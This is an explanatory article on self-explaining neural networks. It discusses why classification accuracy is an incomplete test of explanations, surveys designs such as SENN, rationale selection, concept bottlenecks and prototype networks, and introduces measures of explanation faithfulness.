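# Classification accuracy as the evaluation criterion for self-explaining neural networks

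## Two ways to explain a classifier, and two things to measure

In a self-explaining neural network, the variables shown to people as the explanation of a prediction also help compute that prediction. These networks are part of explainable artificial intelligence, a field that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to the people who build them, audit them or are affected by their decisions. Developers report classification accuracy for self-explaining networks as they would for any other classifier. Some treat accuracy as nearly the only thing left to measure, reasoning that an explanation that produces the prediction can hardly misdescribe it.

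A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a loan applicant as likely or unlikely to repay. A neural classifier does this with layers of simple units, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. The last layer gives a score for every class. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of labelled examples. Since a network can memorise those examples, developers test it on others held back from training. Accuracy is the share of these held-back examples for which the predicted class matches the true label.

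Accuracy is easy to compute because it needs only predictions and labels. Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, contrast it with explainability, for which researchers have no agreed measure. Their data also show how high accuracy can mean little. An expert marked 708 of 10,397 short records of students using an algebra tutoring program as attempts to game the system, so a classifier that never flagged a record would be right about 93% of the time.

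*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand. Most methods explain one prediction at a time. The explanation may be a score for each input feature, a selected part of the input (such as the two sentences of a film review that the classification is based on), a set of named concepts such as "wing colour", or a stored example that resembles the input.

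### One loan decision, explained afterwards and by construction

FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, released about 10,000 real applications for home-equity credit lines. Each has 23 features and a label showing whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Roughly half did. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained many kinds of model on these records. The best of their eight-layer fully connected networks classified 72.2% of held-out applicants correctly.

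Suppose a bank used that network and turned somebody down. The network's weights don't provide a readable reason, so the bank would have to run a separate procedure on the finished network to get one. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. Two popular procedures, LIME and SHAP, work roughly by altering the applicant's record in many ways, feeding the altered copies to the network, and inferring from the changes in output how much each feature mattered. This works on any model because it uses only inputs and outputs, but the explanation can be wrong. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) point out in *Aligned explanations in neural networks* that when features are correlated, several sets of scores can fit the network's behaviour around one input equally well, and at most one of them matches what the network does. The loan records probably contain such correlated features, for example the age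 of the oldest account and the average age of all accounts.

Borrowers already face this kind of problem. Chen and colleagues describe a credit-score notice in which the agency congratulates a customer on low credit usage but also warns that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. The formula is secret, so the customer cannot tell whether to use more credit or less.

Their own model has the form of a small neural network with ten hidden units, but a person can read every step. Each hidden unit covers one group of related features, such as past delinquencies or the length of the credit history. Within a group, the model turns each feature into yes/no conditions and adds a fixed number of points for every condition that holds. Take the "external risk estimate", a consolidated risk marker on which low values are bad. An applicant with a value of 33 falls below all four thresholds,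 which adds 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768 points to a starting value of −1.094, for a total of 1.799. The points in group *k* then give a risk *r<sub>k</sub>* for that group, and a weighted sum of the ten group risks gives the overall risk of default:

$$r_k(x)=\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_{p\in P_k} f_p(x_p)\Big),\qquad r(x)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k\,r_k(x)\Big)$$

Here *f<sub>p</sub>* is the points table for feature *p*, *P<sub>k</sub>* is the set of features in group *k*, the *b*'s and *α*'s are learned constants, and *σ* is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For one demonstration applicant, the model gives a 95.2% risk of default. The largest terms *α<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>* in the sum are 1.973 for delinquency and 1.947 for length of credit history.

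Those two figures are numbers the model itself adds up, not estimates obtained by probing it, and a smaller delinquency term would have lowered the predicted risk. Chen and colleagues derive a shorter list of reasons from them: four conditions, such as an average account age of 48 months or less, all from the two largest groups. The full sum describes the model exactly, but the list leaves out eight of the ten groups, so even in this very clear case it matters which of the two one calls the explanation.

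Readability did not reduce accuracy here. The additive model classified 73.8% of held-out applicants correctly, against 67.4% to 73.1% for the ordinary neural networks. That lead does not mean much, because results varied by about two points from one test split to the next, and the networks did markedly better when they received the same yes/no conditions as the additive model. On the same data, *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a model with just two rules of three conditions each that reached 72% accuracy, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. Readable models suit tables of meaningful financial features much better than they suit images.

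Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, distinguish the two approaches by when the explanation is produced. A post-hoc method applies a separate explainer to a trained model, while a self-explaining network gives its prediction and explanation together. Timing alone is not quite enough to separate them, because some networks compute feature scores in a side branch parallel to the prediction. Lobet and Chiaromonte object that such scores are not used to construct the prediction and so deserve the same doubts as post-hoc ones. The prediction must also be computed from the explanation, as the loan score is computed from its ten terms.

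### Correct, faithful, convincing

Accuracy measures how often a classifier's predictions are right, but it doesn't measure the quality of the explanations that come with them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects how the model reaches its output, and plausibility is the degree to which people find it convincing.

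Their example of why the difference matters is a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether an offender will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. If it is plausible and unfaithful, that may be the worst case of all, since the judge has no reason to look further. Lending law raises the same issue. US creditors who refuse a loan must state their "principal reasons", and according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, both the regulation and the purposes behind it require those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. A reason that merely sounds sensible would not do. (What exactly one should compute to check this is less settled. Shanklin and colleagues show that existing measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations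 in opposite orders.)

An explanation can also be faithful but look wrong. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) retells a case in which researchers fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. One term lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, because the hospitals had treated asthmatic patients so aggressively that fewer of them died. The term was perfectly faithful to the model, but any doctor would have found it absurd. It probably improved accuracy too, since held-out patients from the same records would have had the same aggressive care. If hospitals had used the model to decide whom to admit, it would have given asthmatic patients low priority.

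So a model can be accurate and its explanation faithful even if the model misrepresents how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026) make this point about scientific uses of machine learning in general in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Comparing predictions with outcomes tests the model's reliability, and comparing the explanation with the model tests faithfulness. Neither comparison uses the structure of the phenomenon being modeled, so greater reliability or faithfulness cannot establish that the model works as the phenomenon does.

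The confusion mostly arises because people judge explanations by looking at them. Nauta and colleagues stress that people cannot tell by inspection whether an odd-looking explanation comes from a fault in the model or in the explanation method. Good-looking explanations can also mislead. They cite work showing that saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's output, can closely resemble the output of a plain edge detector, so a neat outline of the object looks like an explanation whatever the network was computing. Even so, of the more than 300 papers they reviewed that introduced explanation methods, one in three offered only anecdotal examples.

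Measuring whether explanations help users does not solve this, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. Imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their performance would improve, even though every highlight misdescribes the model. FICO used a stricter test in the public challenge for which it released the loan data. Data scientists saw the explanations without the model's predictions and had to guess what the model would output. Correct guesses counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. This test at least has the right target for faithfulness, because people have to predict the model's behaviour rather than the truth. But they can still guess the output correctly with a wrong idea of how the model produced it.

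### Predictive and descriptive accuracy

Murdoch and colleagues built these distinctions into a framework they call PDR, for predictive, descriptive, relevant. In their framework, errors can enter at two places when somebody uses a model to learn something. The model may approximate the data badly, which is a failure of predictive accuracy, or the explanation may approximate the model badly, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy. They define descriptive accuracy as the degree to which an interpretation method "objectively captures the relationships learned" by the model. This is roughly the same as faithfulness. Predictive accuracy is somewhat broader than the share of correct predictions, because it also covers whether errors are concentrated in one class and whether predictions change a lot when the training set is slightly smaller.

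Relevancy, the remaining part, means that an explanation gives a particular audience insight into a problem they care about. A relevant explanation can be implausible, as with the asthma term, which was relevant to the doctors because it looked wrong.

The framework is useful here because post-hoc and built-in explanations affect the two kinds of accuracy differently. A post-hoc method starts from a finished model, so predictive accuracy is already fixed. Two conflicting explanations of the eight-layer loan network would share its 72.2% accuracy, so that figure could not help anyone choose between them. Building the explanation in means restricting the model's form. That should raise descriptive accuracy, but it may lower predictive accuracy if the restricted form cannot capture the data. Accuracy is therefore worth reporting for a self-explaining network, since building in the explanation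 may have reduced it. In practice, Ji and colleagues note, evaluations of post-hoc methods often cover only the explanations, while those of self-explaining networks also cover task performance.

This is a reason to report how much accuracy is lost, however, and that loss is little evidence of how good the explanation is. Murdoch and colleagues rely on simplicity for that quality. Their examples of built-in explanation include a list of seven if-then statements that predicts stroke risk, learned from the records of 12,586 patients, which a doctor can work through by hand. For neural networks with attention (learned weights over parts of the input) or a modular design, they claim only "limited insight". Most self-explaining networks are of this harder kind. The prediction does use the explanation, but a large, unreadable network computes the explanation, and sometimes another one turns it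 into a class. The framework can't settle whether the descriptive accuracy of a seven-line rule list carries over to such a design. Checking is also difficult, because Murdoch and colleagues concede that descriptive accuracy is generally very hard to measure. Predictive accuracy is easy to measure, so it is tempting to use it as a substitute.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that inherent interpretability is a claim to verify with the same tests that post-hoc methods face, not a guarantee to take on trust. Researchers once regarded attention weights as inherently interpretable, until experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues write the self-explaining case as *e* = *f*, meaning that the explanation method and the model are the same. If that identity holds, it seems the explanation cannot be unfaithful. Yet Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a network whose feature scores enter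 the prediction through a plain sum, and one version classified toy images with high accuracy while its scores identified the relevant shapes barely better than chance. Their result raises the question of whether accuracy is the right test of an explanation that produces the prediction.

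## Four designs in which the explanation produces the prediction

The best-known self-explaining networks compute the class from weighted terms, selected words, named concepts or similarities to stored examples. They differ in where they put the large networks that people can't interpret. This matters for evaluation because a design guarantees only how the explanation is used to compute the output. How the network arrives at the explanation, and whether the explanation means what readers think it means, depend on training.

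### Weighted terms that change with the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of input features. People can read such a model because the features are things somebody measured, each weight gives the size and direction of one feature's effect, and the effects simply add up. Their self-explaining neural network, or SENN, keeps the sum but changes what goes into it. Concepts *h<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) take the place of the raw features, and a neural network computes new weights *θ<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) for every input *x*:

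$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

The explanation is the list of *k* pairs, each with a concept's value (how strongly the concept is present) and its weight. If there are several classes, the network computes a separate set of weights for each, and people normally see the set for the predicted class.

Suppose the input is a handwritten digit and the network has two concepts, one that responds to diagonal strokes and one that responds to closed loops. Their values are *h* = (0.8, 0.5), and the weights for the class "7" are *θ* = (2, −1). The diagonal adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the loop adds 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so the score for "7" is 1.1. The diagonal counts in favour of a 7 and the loop against it. These products are needed to interpret the score because the weights alone can mislead. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, by four graduate students who rebuilt the system, points out that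 learned concept values may be negative, in which case a positive weight lowers the score. Similarly, if the loop's value were −0.5, its weight of −1 would raise the total to 2.1.

The full definition allows other ways of combining the terms, *f*(*x*) = *g*(*θ*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub>, …, *θ<sub>k</sub>h<sub>k</sub>*), and sets five conditions:

- P1: *g* is monotone and treats the terms separately, so it never multiplies one by another.
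- P2: Raising a term never lowers the output.
- P3: The weights are stable. Near any input *x*<sub>0</sub>, they change by at most a constant times the change in the concepts: ‖*θ*(*x*) − *θ*(*x*<sub>0</sub>)‖ ≤ *L*‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*<sub>0</sub>)‖. The constant *L* may differ from place to place.
- P4: Each *h<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is an interpretable representation of the input.
- P5: The number of concepts *k* is small.

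A plain sum satisfies P1 and P2, and the designer chooses *k*. No formula can enforce P4, because it is a judgement about what people understand, so the design depends on P3. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that if *θ* can be any deep network, the model is "surely no more interpretable than" an ordinary one. In an extreme case, a SENN could have a single concept that always equals 1. Its weight could then be the score of any deep classifier, and a typical explanation would read 1 × 3.7 = 3.7, which is correct but doesn't explain the score.

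Milder versions of the problem are harder to notice. Somebody who has seen the explanation of the digit would expect a slightly stronger diagonal, 0.9 instead of 0.8, to raise the score from 1.1 to 1.3. But the network also recomputes the weights, and if the first one falls from 2 to 1.5, the score drops to 0.85. To discourage this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta=\big\|\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J^h_x(x)\big\|$$

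The first term is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. The second is the rate at which it would change if the concepts varied but the weights stayed fixed (*J* is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input). For a plain sum, the product rule gives the difference between them as ∑ *h<sub>i</sub>*∇*θ<sub>i</sub>*, the part of the change that comes from changes in the weights. The penalty is only a proxy for P3, since changes in several weights can cancel out, and it discourages such changes without ruling them out.

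The complete training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\theta+\xi\,\mathcal{L}_h(x,\hat{x})$$

*L<sub>y</sub>* is the usual classification loss, and *λ* sets how heavily the network is penalised for unstable weights. The last part applies when the network has to learn its own concepts, which it does with an autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. *L<sub>h</sub>* penalises poor reconstructions *x̂*, and a sparsity term keeps most concepts inactive on any one input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show what a concept stands for by displaying the training examples on which its value is highest.

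The architecture guarantees the sum, but not that the weights are stable or the concepts meaningful. The weight network *θ* is opaque in every SENN and is usually the larger part. For small colour photographs, it has five convolutional layers and the concept encoder has two. For tables of data, *h*(*x*) is just the input, so *θ* is the only opaque part. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also count it as an advantage that one can remove a concept cleanly by setting its weight to zero, whereas removing a pixel from an ordinary network's input means painting it black or grey. Setting the weight to zero deletes the concept's term from the sum, but the network computes all the other weights from the whole input, so they can still reflect whatever the concept was responding to.

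Lobet and Chiaromonte object to the version with learned concepts. An ordinary classifier has one black box, which learns the features that the last layer combines in a weighted sum, while SENN multiplies the outputs of two. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) makes the related point that a linear last layer makes ordinary image networks structurally analogous to self-explaining ones. The objection seems right for learned concepts, and the students' experience supports it. Explanations that made sense were rare, and a single concept could mix a digit's thickness with its roundness. The objection is much weaker when the concepts are measured quantities. Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore require features that people can already interpret, such as pixels, and let the network learn only the coefficients. They call an explanation "aligned" if it is part of the model, a simple operation turns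 it directly into the prediction, and it refers only to fully interpretable features.

### Selecting the words first

A select-then-predict network offers a different guarantee, about what information reaches the part that makes the prediction. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) train two networks together, a selector and a predictor. The selector receives the whole text and marks every word *t* with *z<sub>t</sub>* = 1 (keep) or *z<sub>t</sub>* = 0 (drop). The predictor computes the output from the kept words alone. These words are the explanation, which Lei and colleagues call a rationale.

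Their main data are about 1.5 million beer reviews with separate star ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. If a review gives five stars for looks, the selector should keep a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and drop the rest. Nobody marks such phrases for training, though. The networks have only the ratings to learn from, so the cost of a selection has to express what a good rationale is:

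$$\mathrm{cost}(z,x,y)=\big\|\mathrm{enc}(z,x)-y\big\|_2^2+\lambda_1\|z\|+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

Here enc(*z*, *x*) is the predictor's output from the kept words and *y* is the true rating. The second term penalises each kept word. The third penalises each switch between keeping and dropping, so it favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set *λ*<sub>2</sub> to twice *λ*<sub>1</sub>. Keeping three neighbouring words in the middle of a review then adds a penalty of 3*λ*<sub>1</sub> for the words and 4*λ*<sub>1</sub> for the two switches, 7*λ*<sub>1</sub> in all. Three separate words involve six switches and add 15*λ*<sub>1</sub>, so keeping them is worthwhile only if they improve the prediction a good deal.

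Since a word is either in or out, training cannot adjust a selection by small steps. The selector therefore outputs probabilities *p*(*z*|*x*), and training minimises the expected cost. For each review, the procedure draws a few selections at random, computes their costs, and estimates the gradient for the selector's parameters *φ* from

$$\nabla_\varphi\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z|x)}\big[\mathrm{cost}(z,x,y)\,\nabla_\varphi\log p(z|x)\big]$$

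In effect, selections with a low loss become more likely and those with a high loss less likely. Predicting star ratings is a regression task, but the method also works for classification with little change. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) gives the standard version, which replaces the squared error with cross-entropy (a loss that is large when the true class gets a low probability) and keeps the terms that favor short, coherent selections.

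The predictor cannot use the content of a word it never receives. This guarantee about the input is stronger than SENN's, because SENN's weights may depend on anything in *x*. But both parts are recurrent neural networks, so people cannot read why the selector kept these words or how the predictor used them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the method as transparent about what part of the input it uses but not about how it uses it. (Jaakkola is an author of both papers.) The guarantee also has a gap, because the selector receives the whole text and could pass the answer on through its choice of words instead of their content, a failure called encoding.

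Prediction error is tied more directly to the explanation here than in SENN. Lei and colleagues require a rationale to be short and sufficient, so the predictor should reach nearly the same output from it as from the full text. The loss function, however, compares the output with the true rating, not with the full-text prediction, so training rewards accurate prediction from the kept words alone. If that accuracy is high on new reviews, the kept words, together with the way the selector chose them, must carry enough information to predict the rating.

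To check the rationales themselves, Lei and colleagues used about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspect it discusses. Of the words selected for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, compared with 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A network with attention weights reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% on the same aspects with about the same number of words. These are good results, but they measure agreement with human readers, so they are evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. They also depend partly on how the data were prepared. Ratings of different aspects of the same beer have an average correlation of 63.5%, so praise for the taste helps to predict the score for smell. Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of reviews in which the ratings diverged more. On the full data, a selector could presumably have kept words about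 the wrong aspect and still predicted well.

### Named concepts as a bottleneck

SENN's learned concepts have no names, so people have to guess their meaning from examples. In a concept bottleneck model, annotators supply the names in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the older idea of first predicting a set of human-specified concepts *c*, then predicting the class from those predictions alone. One network *g* maps the input to concept values *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and a second part *f* maps these to the output *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). The explanation people see is *ĉ*.

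Koh and colleagues built such models for two tasks. One model grades arthritis severity from knee x-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other sorts 11,788 photographs of birds into 200 species using 112 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Every training example must be labelled with its concepts as well as its class, which can be expensive, but the finished model needs only the image.

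Training involves two losses. The concept loss *L<sub>C</sub>* measures how far the predicted concepts are from the annotations, and the class loss *L<sub>Y</sub>* measures how far the output is from the true label. Joint training minimises both at once:

$$\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c^{(i)}_j\big)\Big]$$

Sequential training first fits *g* to the concept annotations alone, then fits *f* to the outputs of the finished *g*. Independent training instead fits *f* to the true annotations, so *f* receives predicted concepts only at test time. Joint training becomes sequential training as the weight *λ* grows without limit. If *λ* shrinks to zero, the concept labels no longer affect training, and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer.

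Joint and sequential training differ in how closely they tie a concept variable to its name. In sequential training the class labels have no influence on *g*, so a variable named "black wing" is fitted only to the annotations for black wings. In joint training, classification errors also adjust *g*, and the variable can move away from its name wherever that helps to identify the species. On the birds, the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of test images and the sequential one 24.3%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. Their average concept errors were almost the same, at 3.1% and 3.4%. Some of the joint model's advantage may therefore come from concept leakage, which is information about the class that the concept variables carry beyond their names. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) treats sequential training as a compromise. It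 reduces leakage because the concept predictor learns separately, and unlike independent training it trains *f* on the same imperfect concept values that *f* will receive in use.

The bottleneck in the bird model can carry more information than the diagram suggests, and the concept names may describe that information less precisely. In the joint and sequential versions, *f* receives raw scores instead of yes-or-no answers. A score can be any real number, so it can encode more than the answer to the question about the wing. When Koh and colleagues converted the joint model's scores into probabilities, its error rose to 22.4%, though they suspect that the conversion simply made training harder. They also cleaned up the noisy annotations by majority vote within each species, so the labels describe the species more than the individual picture. If more than half of the crows in the data have black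 wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings, even in a photograph that does not show them.

By construction, the image can affect the output only through *ĉ*, and anyone can edit *ĉ* and see how the output changes. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value and see the new predicted grade. In a simulation on the x-rays, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with the radiologists' own values cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Such edits show how the model depends on its own variables but, as Koh and colleagues note, they do not show what would happen if the knee itself changed. Some designers add a direct connection from image to output when the concepts are incomplete, which weakens the guarantee that editing *ĉ* controls the prediction.

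The image network *g* remains opaque in both tasks. The last step *f* is a single linear layer for the birds but a three-layer network for the x-rays, so a person who knows all ten clinical values cannot read off how they produce the grade. The guarantee also does not cover whether each variable represents the concept it is named after. When Koh and colleagues lowered *λ* to 0.01 on the x-rays, substituting the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse, which should not happen if the variables really stood for their concepts.

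### Similarity to stored examples

Prototype networks explain their predictions by comparison and need no concept labels. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) modelled their network, ProtoPNet, on how a birdwatcher might justify an identification, by pointing out that the head looks like a typical sparrow's head. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each of the 200 bird species, or 2,000 in total.

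A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each described by a list of at least 128 numbers. A prototype *p<sub>j</sub>* is a list of the same length. The network compares it with every cell *z̃*, converts distances into similarities, and keeps the highest one:

$$g_j=\max_{\tilde z}\;\log\frac{\|\tilde z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|\tilde z-p_j\|^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. The score approaches zero for distant cells and rises steeply when a cell almost coincides with the prototype. In one example from the paper, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on the prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Under the formula, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

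A linear layer takes a weighted sum of the similarities, with one weight for each pair of prototype and class. In Chen and colleagues' main example, a woodpecker, the terms for the correct species include a head similarity of 6.499 and a wing similarity of 4.392. The explanation shows the matched region of the new image, the prototype it resembles, the similarity and the weight.

Training goes through three stages and can repeat them. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes while the weights of the last layer stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and any other. The loss is

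$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{CrsEnt}\big(\hat y_i,y_i\big)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sep}$$

CrsEnt is the classification loss. Clst is the average squared distance between an image's best-matching cell and the nearest prototype of the image's class, so lowering it pulls the two together. Sep is the negative of the corresponding distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, so lowering it pushes the cell and that prototype apart.

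In the second stage, called projection, each prototype takes on the numbers the network computed for the nearest cell from a training image of its class. Chen and colleagues can therefore equate a prototype with a piece of a real photograph. The third stage adjusts only the last layer, with a penalty that drives the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero. The network then relies less on arguments such as "it resembles a cardinal, so it can't be a jay".

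Projection could change the predictions, but a theorem in the paper limits how much. If the prototypes move only a little and some simplifying assumptions hold, no class score gets worse by more than *m* log((1 + *δ*)(2 − *δ*)), where *m* is the number of prototypes per class and *δ*, between 0 and 1, sets how far they may move. An image keeps its predicted class if its two highest scores differ by at least twice this bound. The product inside the logarithm is never below 2, so with ten prototypes per class the scores must differ by at least about 14 points. A good match with one prototype adds only 4 to 6 points, so the theorem's guarantee covers only confident predictions. It also doesn't address what the prototypes mean to a person.

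Chen and colleagues claim that their explanations "are actually used during classification", unlike post-hoc ones. This is true of the similarity scores and the weighted sum, but the network compares lists of numbers, not the rectangles of pixels that people see. To draw a rectangle, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the image and enclose the pixels in the top 5%. This method does not ensure that two patches that are close in the opaque network's numbers also look alike to a person, that they are close for the reason a person would assume, or that the rectangle covers the pixels that mattered.

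*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) replaces projection with a trained decoder, a network that turns any prototype back into an image. The prototypes no longer have to coincide with real examples, which gives the classifier more freedom, but people then depend on another neural network to see them. The paper calls a model transparent if it classifies from its concepts without a complex black box in between and if people can view those concepts as inputs, which a design can settle by itself. Trustworthiness is a separate requirement that includes accuracy on a par with the closest ordinary network, similar explanations for similar images, and explanations that represent the real contribution of the input features.

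### Additive and B-cos networks

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) give each input feature its own small network and add the outputs to a constant: *β* + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f<sub>K</sub>*(*x<sub>K</sub>*). Each network takes a single number as input, so a plotted curve shows everything it does, and the curves together describe exactly how the model computes its prediction. However, the model cannot represent interactions between features, and the curves are only as meaningful as the features themselves.

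B-cos networks handle images, and their guarantee is also exact. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) replaces the weighted sum inside each unit with ‖*x*‖ · |cos(*x*, *w*)|<sup>*B*</sup>, multiplied by the sign of the cosine. The cosine measures how closely the unit's input *x* lines up with its weights *w*. Larger values of *B* suppress poor matches. With *B* = 2, for example, a cosine of 0.5 yields a quarter of the maximum output instead of half. The whole network then computes *f*(*x*) = *W*(*x*)*x*, which is SENN's formula with pixels as concepts. *W*(*x*) is a single matrix that depends on the input, and its row for the predicted class serves as the explanation.

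An explanation can be exact by construction and still be useless to a reader. Böhle and colleagues note that common networks built from piecewise-linear units also reduce to an accurate linear summary at every input, but that people generally cannot make sense of those summaries, which also do poorly on quantitative tests. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to networks that classify graphs, draws the same contrast. B-cos adds a pressure during training that makes its summaries useful. A unit reaches its maximum output only when its weights point in the same direction as its input, so raising the score of the correct class pulls the weights towards patterns typical of that class.

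### How the designs have developed

In their survey, Ji and colleagues sort self-explaining networks into five families by whether the explanation takes the form of feature attributions, explicit functions, concepts, prototypes or logical rules. SENN, select-then-predict, additive and B-cos networks belong to the feature-attribution family. In SENN the coefficients are real numbers under a gradient constraint, and in select-then-predict networks they can only be 0 or 1. They repeat the warning from 2018 in general form, that a separate structure for contributions does not guarantee that the contributions are meaningful, because without explicit constraints the values may encode spurious correlations or depend on interactions between features. They observe that the later models that follow SENN's framework nevertheless depart from its gradient constraint.

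Concept models have changed mostly in ways that relax the original bottleneck. A single number often fails to capture a complex concept, so some newer models represent each concept by a vector. Ji and colleagues place eight of the 26 concept models in their overview in this group. Other models add side channels for information that the named concepts miss, or reduce annotation by having a language model propose the concepts. These changes address shortcomings in accuracy and cost. But each concept's vector contains many numbers that nobody reads one by one, and a side channel means the output no longer depends on the concepts alone.

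Among prototype networks, ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, which greatly reduces their number. The design has also been applied beyond photographs. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) describes XSEC, which learns prototypes for each class and a mask for each prototype. XSEC uses an input's similarities to the prototypes both to classify it and to score the importance of its features.

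## How the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations is measured

Explanations have no equivalent of the true labels used to measure classification accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that researchers who already knew which features mattered to a network would not need a method to estimate this. Researchers therefore usually derive a prediction about the network's behaviour from the explanation and test it. For instance, if an explanation identifies two words of a review as important, deleting them should change the output. Researchers devised these tests mainly to compare post-hoc methods, but most require only a network, some inputs and the explanations, so they can also be run on self-explaining networks.

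### Agreement with a stand-in model

Some post-hoc methods explain a network by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. The obvious test is whether this stand-in gives the same answers as the network. Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, report this agreement rate next to accuracy. For a network *g*, a stand-in *h* and *N* test examples, agreement is

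$$ \text{agreement}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[\hat y_g(x_i)=\hat y_h(x_i)\big]$$

where *ŷ* is the predicted class and each match counts as 1. Agreement does not involve the true labels, so one can check it on any new input.

Iwata and Yoshikawa's stand-in model classifies an input by its weighted similarity to a few training examples, which people can look at. When they trained a network normally and fitted the stand-in afterwards, the network's accuracy was high but the stand-in often disagreed with it, because so few examples could not reproduce what the network did. Training both models together, with a penalty for disagreement, kept accuracy about as high and raised agreement. When they used the stand-in itself as the classifier, accuracy was low, but agreement was exactly 1 on every dataset because the model was being compared with itself.

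Agreement measures only whether the explanation predicts the class the network will output, which is a weak test of faithfulness. On the tutoring data described earlier, a stand-in that never flags anything would agree with a perfect classifier on about 93% of records but would explain none of the classifier's flags.

### Keeping the explanation or deleting it

Explanations that pick out part of the input allow a more direct test. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which annotators had marked the supporting passages, and proposed two measures of faithfulness for them. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability the model gives to the class it predicts for the full input, and keep that class fixed throughout. If *R* is the set of words in the explanation, *x<sub>R</sub>* the text reduced to those words and *x*<sub>∖*R*</sub> the text without them, then

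$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure a drop in the probability of the model's original prediction. Sufficiency is the drop when the model sees only the words chosen by the explanation, so a good explanation has a low score. Comprehensiveness measures how necessary those words are by the drop when they are removed, so a good explanation has a high score.

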